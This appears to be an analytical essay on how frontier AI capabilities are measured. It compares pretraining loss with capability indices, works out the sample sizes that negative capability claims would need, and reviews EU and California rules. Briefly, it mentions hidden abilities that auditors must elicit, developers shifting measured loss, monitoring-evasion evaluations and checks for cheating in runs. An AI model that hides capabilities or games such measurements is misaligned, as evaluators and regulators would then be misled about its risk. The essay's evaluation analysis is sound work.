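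Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. The paper compares loss with a capability index that combines many benchmarks, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces these figures:

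| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores below o1 and o3.

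Developers can measure loss on so much text that sampling error hardly matters. The uncertainty is in how much further training can add at a given loss, and the sample for that is tiny. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 amount to three methods of further training, applied to models with nearly equal loss. The earlier formula for untried methods gives a fourth method about a one in four chance, or more, of beating all three.

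A limit on loss can still slow progress, as Pachocki wants, but it does not put a ceiling on capability. Kaplan also warns that such a limit could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier, and that companies could change the measured loss through their choices in training or test format.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z, which would have an infinitely bad loss on ordinary text. Auditors might have to train a model further to find abilities that its developer had hidden, so even perplexity depends on elicitation. Larsen and colleagues still support limiting perplexity as one measure among several.

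Anthropic wants to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. But a model's score on a capability index is less certain when most benchmarks are too easy for it. This happened with Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on that model's documentation. METR's time horizons have the same weakness.

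### How large the samples would have to be

The formulas for rates and ceilings give the sample that each of these claims would need:

| Claim | Sample used | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do fewer than 1% of tasks of a given length | METR: 228 tasks of all lengths | 299 different tasks of that length, all failed |
| The model completes The Last Ones in fewer than 1% of attempts | 10 attempts | 299 attempts, all failed |
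| The model's ceiling on a similar test is below 10σ | 10 attempts | 6,800 attempts |
| AI less than doubles novices' completion rate | 153 people | about 800 people |

The first row counts different tasks, while the second and third count attempts because they concern a single simulation. The third row assumes that the true ceiling is 5σ above the threshold, that 5% of attempts exceed the threshold and that the score has no built-in maximum.

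The last row reverses the novice trial's test, so the null hypothesis is that AI at least doubles the completion rate. If AI in fact makes no difference and about 6% of each group finishes, around 400 people per group would give an 80% chance of rejecting that hypothesis. The original trial was designed to detect a benefit. At the completion rate the team observed, it would have needed about 440 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

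### What the rules ask for

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lets developers choose how many tasks and runs to use in an evaluation, with no minimum. It asks signatories for evaluations that are reproducible and valid both within the test and outside it, and for elicitation that matches what realistic attackers could do. Developers must also leave a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and the code names weak elicitation as one thing the margin should allow for.

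California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it does not prescribe a statistical test. At the federal level, NIST was still collecting comments on benchmark practices in 2026. A developer could therefore follow all of these texts and still report ten failed attempts as evidence that a model lacks a skill, if it explained its reasoning.

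### Why evaluators rely on margins and judgement

Evaluators have practical reasons for not collecting samples as large as those in the table. METR's standard evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and takes one to two weeks, mostly because of restarts and checks for cheating. Timing human experts costs more, since having one expert attempt each of 299 20-hour tasks would mean paying for about 6,000 hours of skilled work, and some experts would fail. METR gives similar reasons for not reporting the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time. Measuring that length would take many more tasks, and a few broken ones could determine the result.

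In the novice trial, participants spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory. A trial with 800 people would take more than 118,000 hours. Time matters as much as money because models change while a trial is running. GPT-5 came out on day 28 of the trial, and the results appeared about six months after the last session. A larger trial would be more precise, but fewer people would still be using the models it tested when the results came out.

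METR has another reason not to put sample size first, which is that the choice of tasks was the most important source of uncertainty in its analysis, often a factor of two in either direction. An evaluator with money for 200 more tasks has to judge which ones resemble the work that matters, and can't do that with statistics.

These are good reasons for using judgement, but it can still be inaccurate. Before the novice trial, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. They overestimated both the novices and how much AI would help them. Cotra underestimated AI instead. In January 2026 her median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, but by early March she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

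A weak process can also produce good individual decisions. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model under its existing safety level, but thought the company's process for such decisions was breaking down and would not reliably give the right answer for later models.

A wide enough safety margin can absorb errors of judgement, and a record of past forecasts would help an evaluator decide how wide to make it. The margin for time horizons would have to be large, because the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times the estimate, before any allowance for better elicitation.
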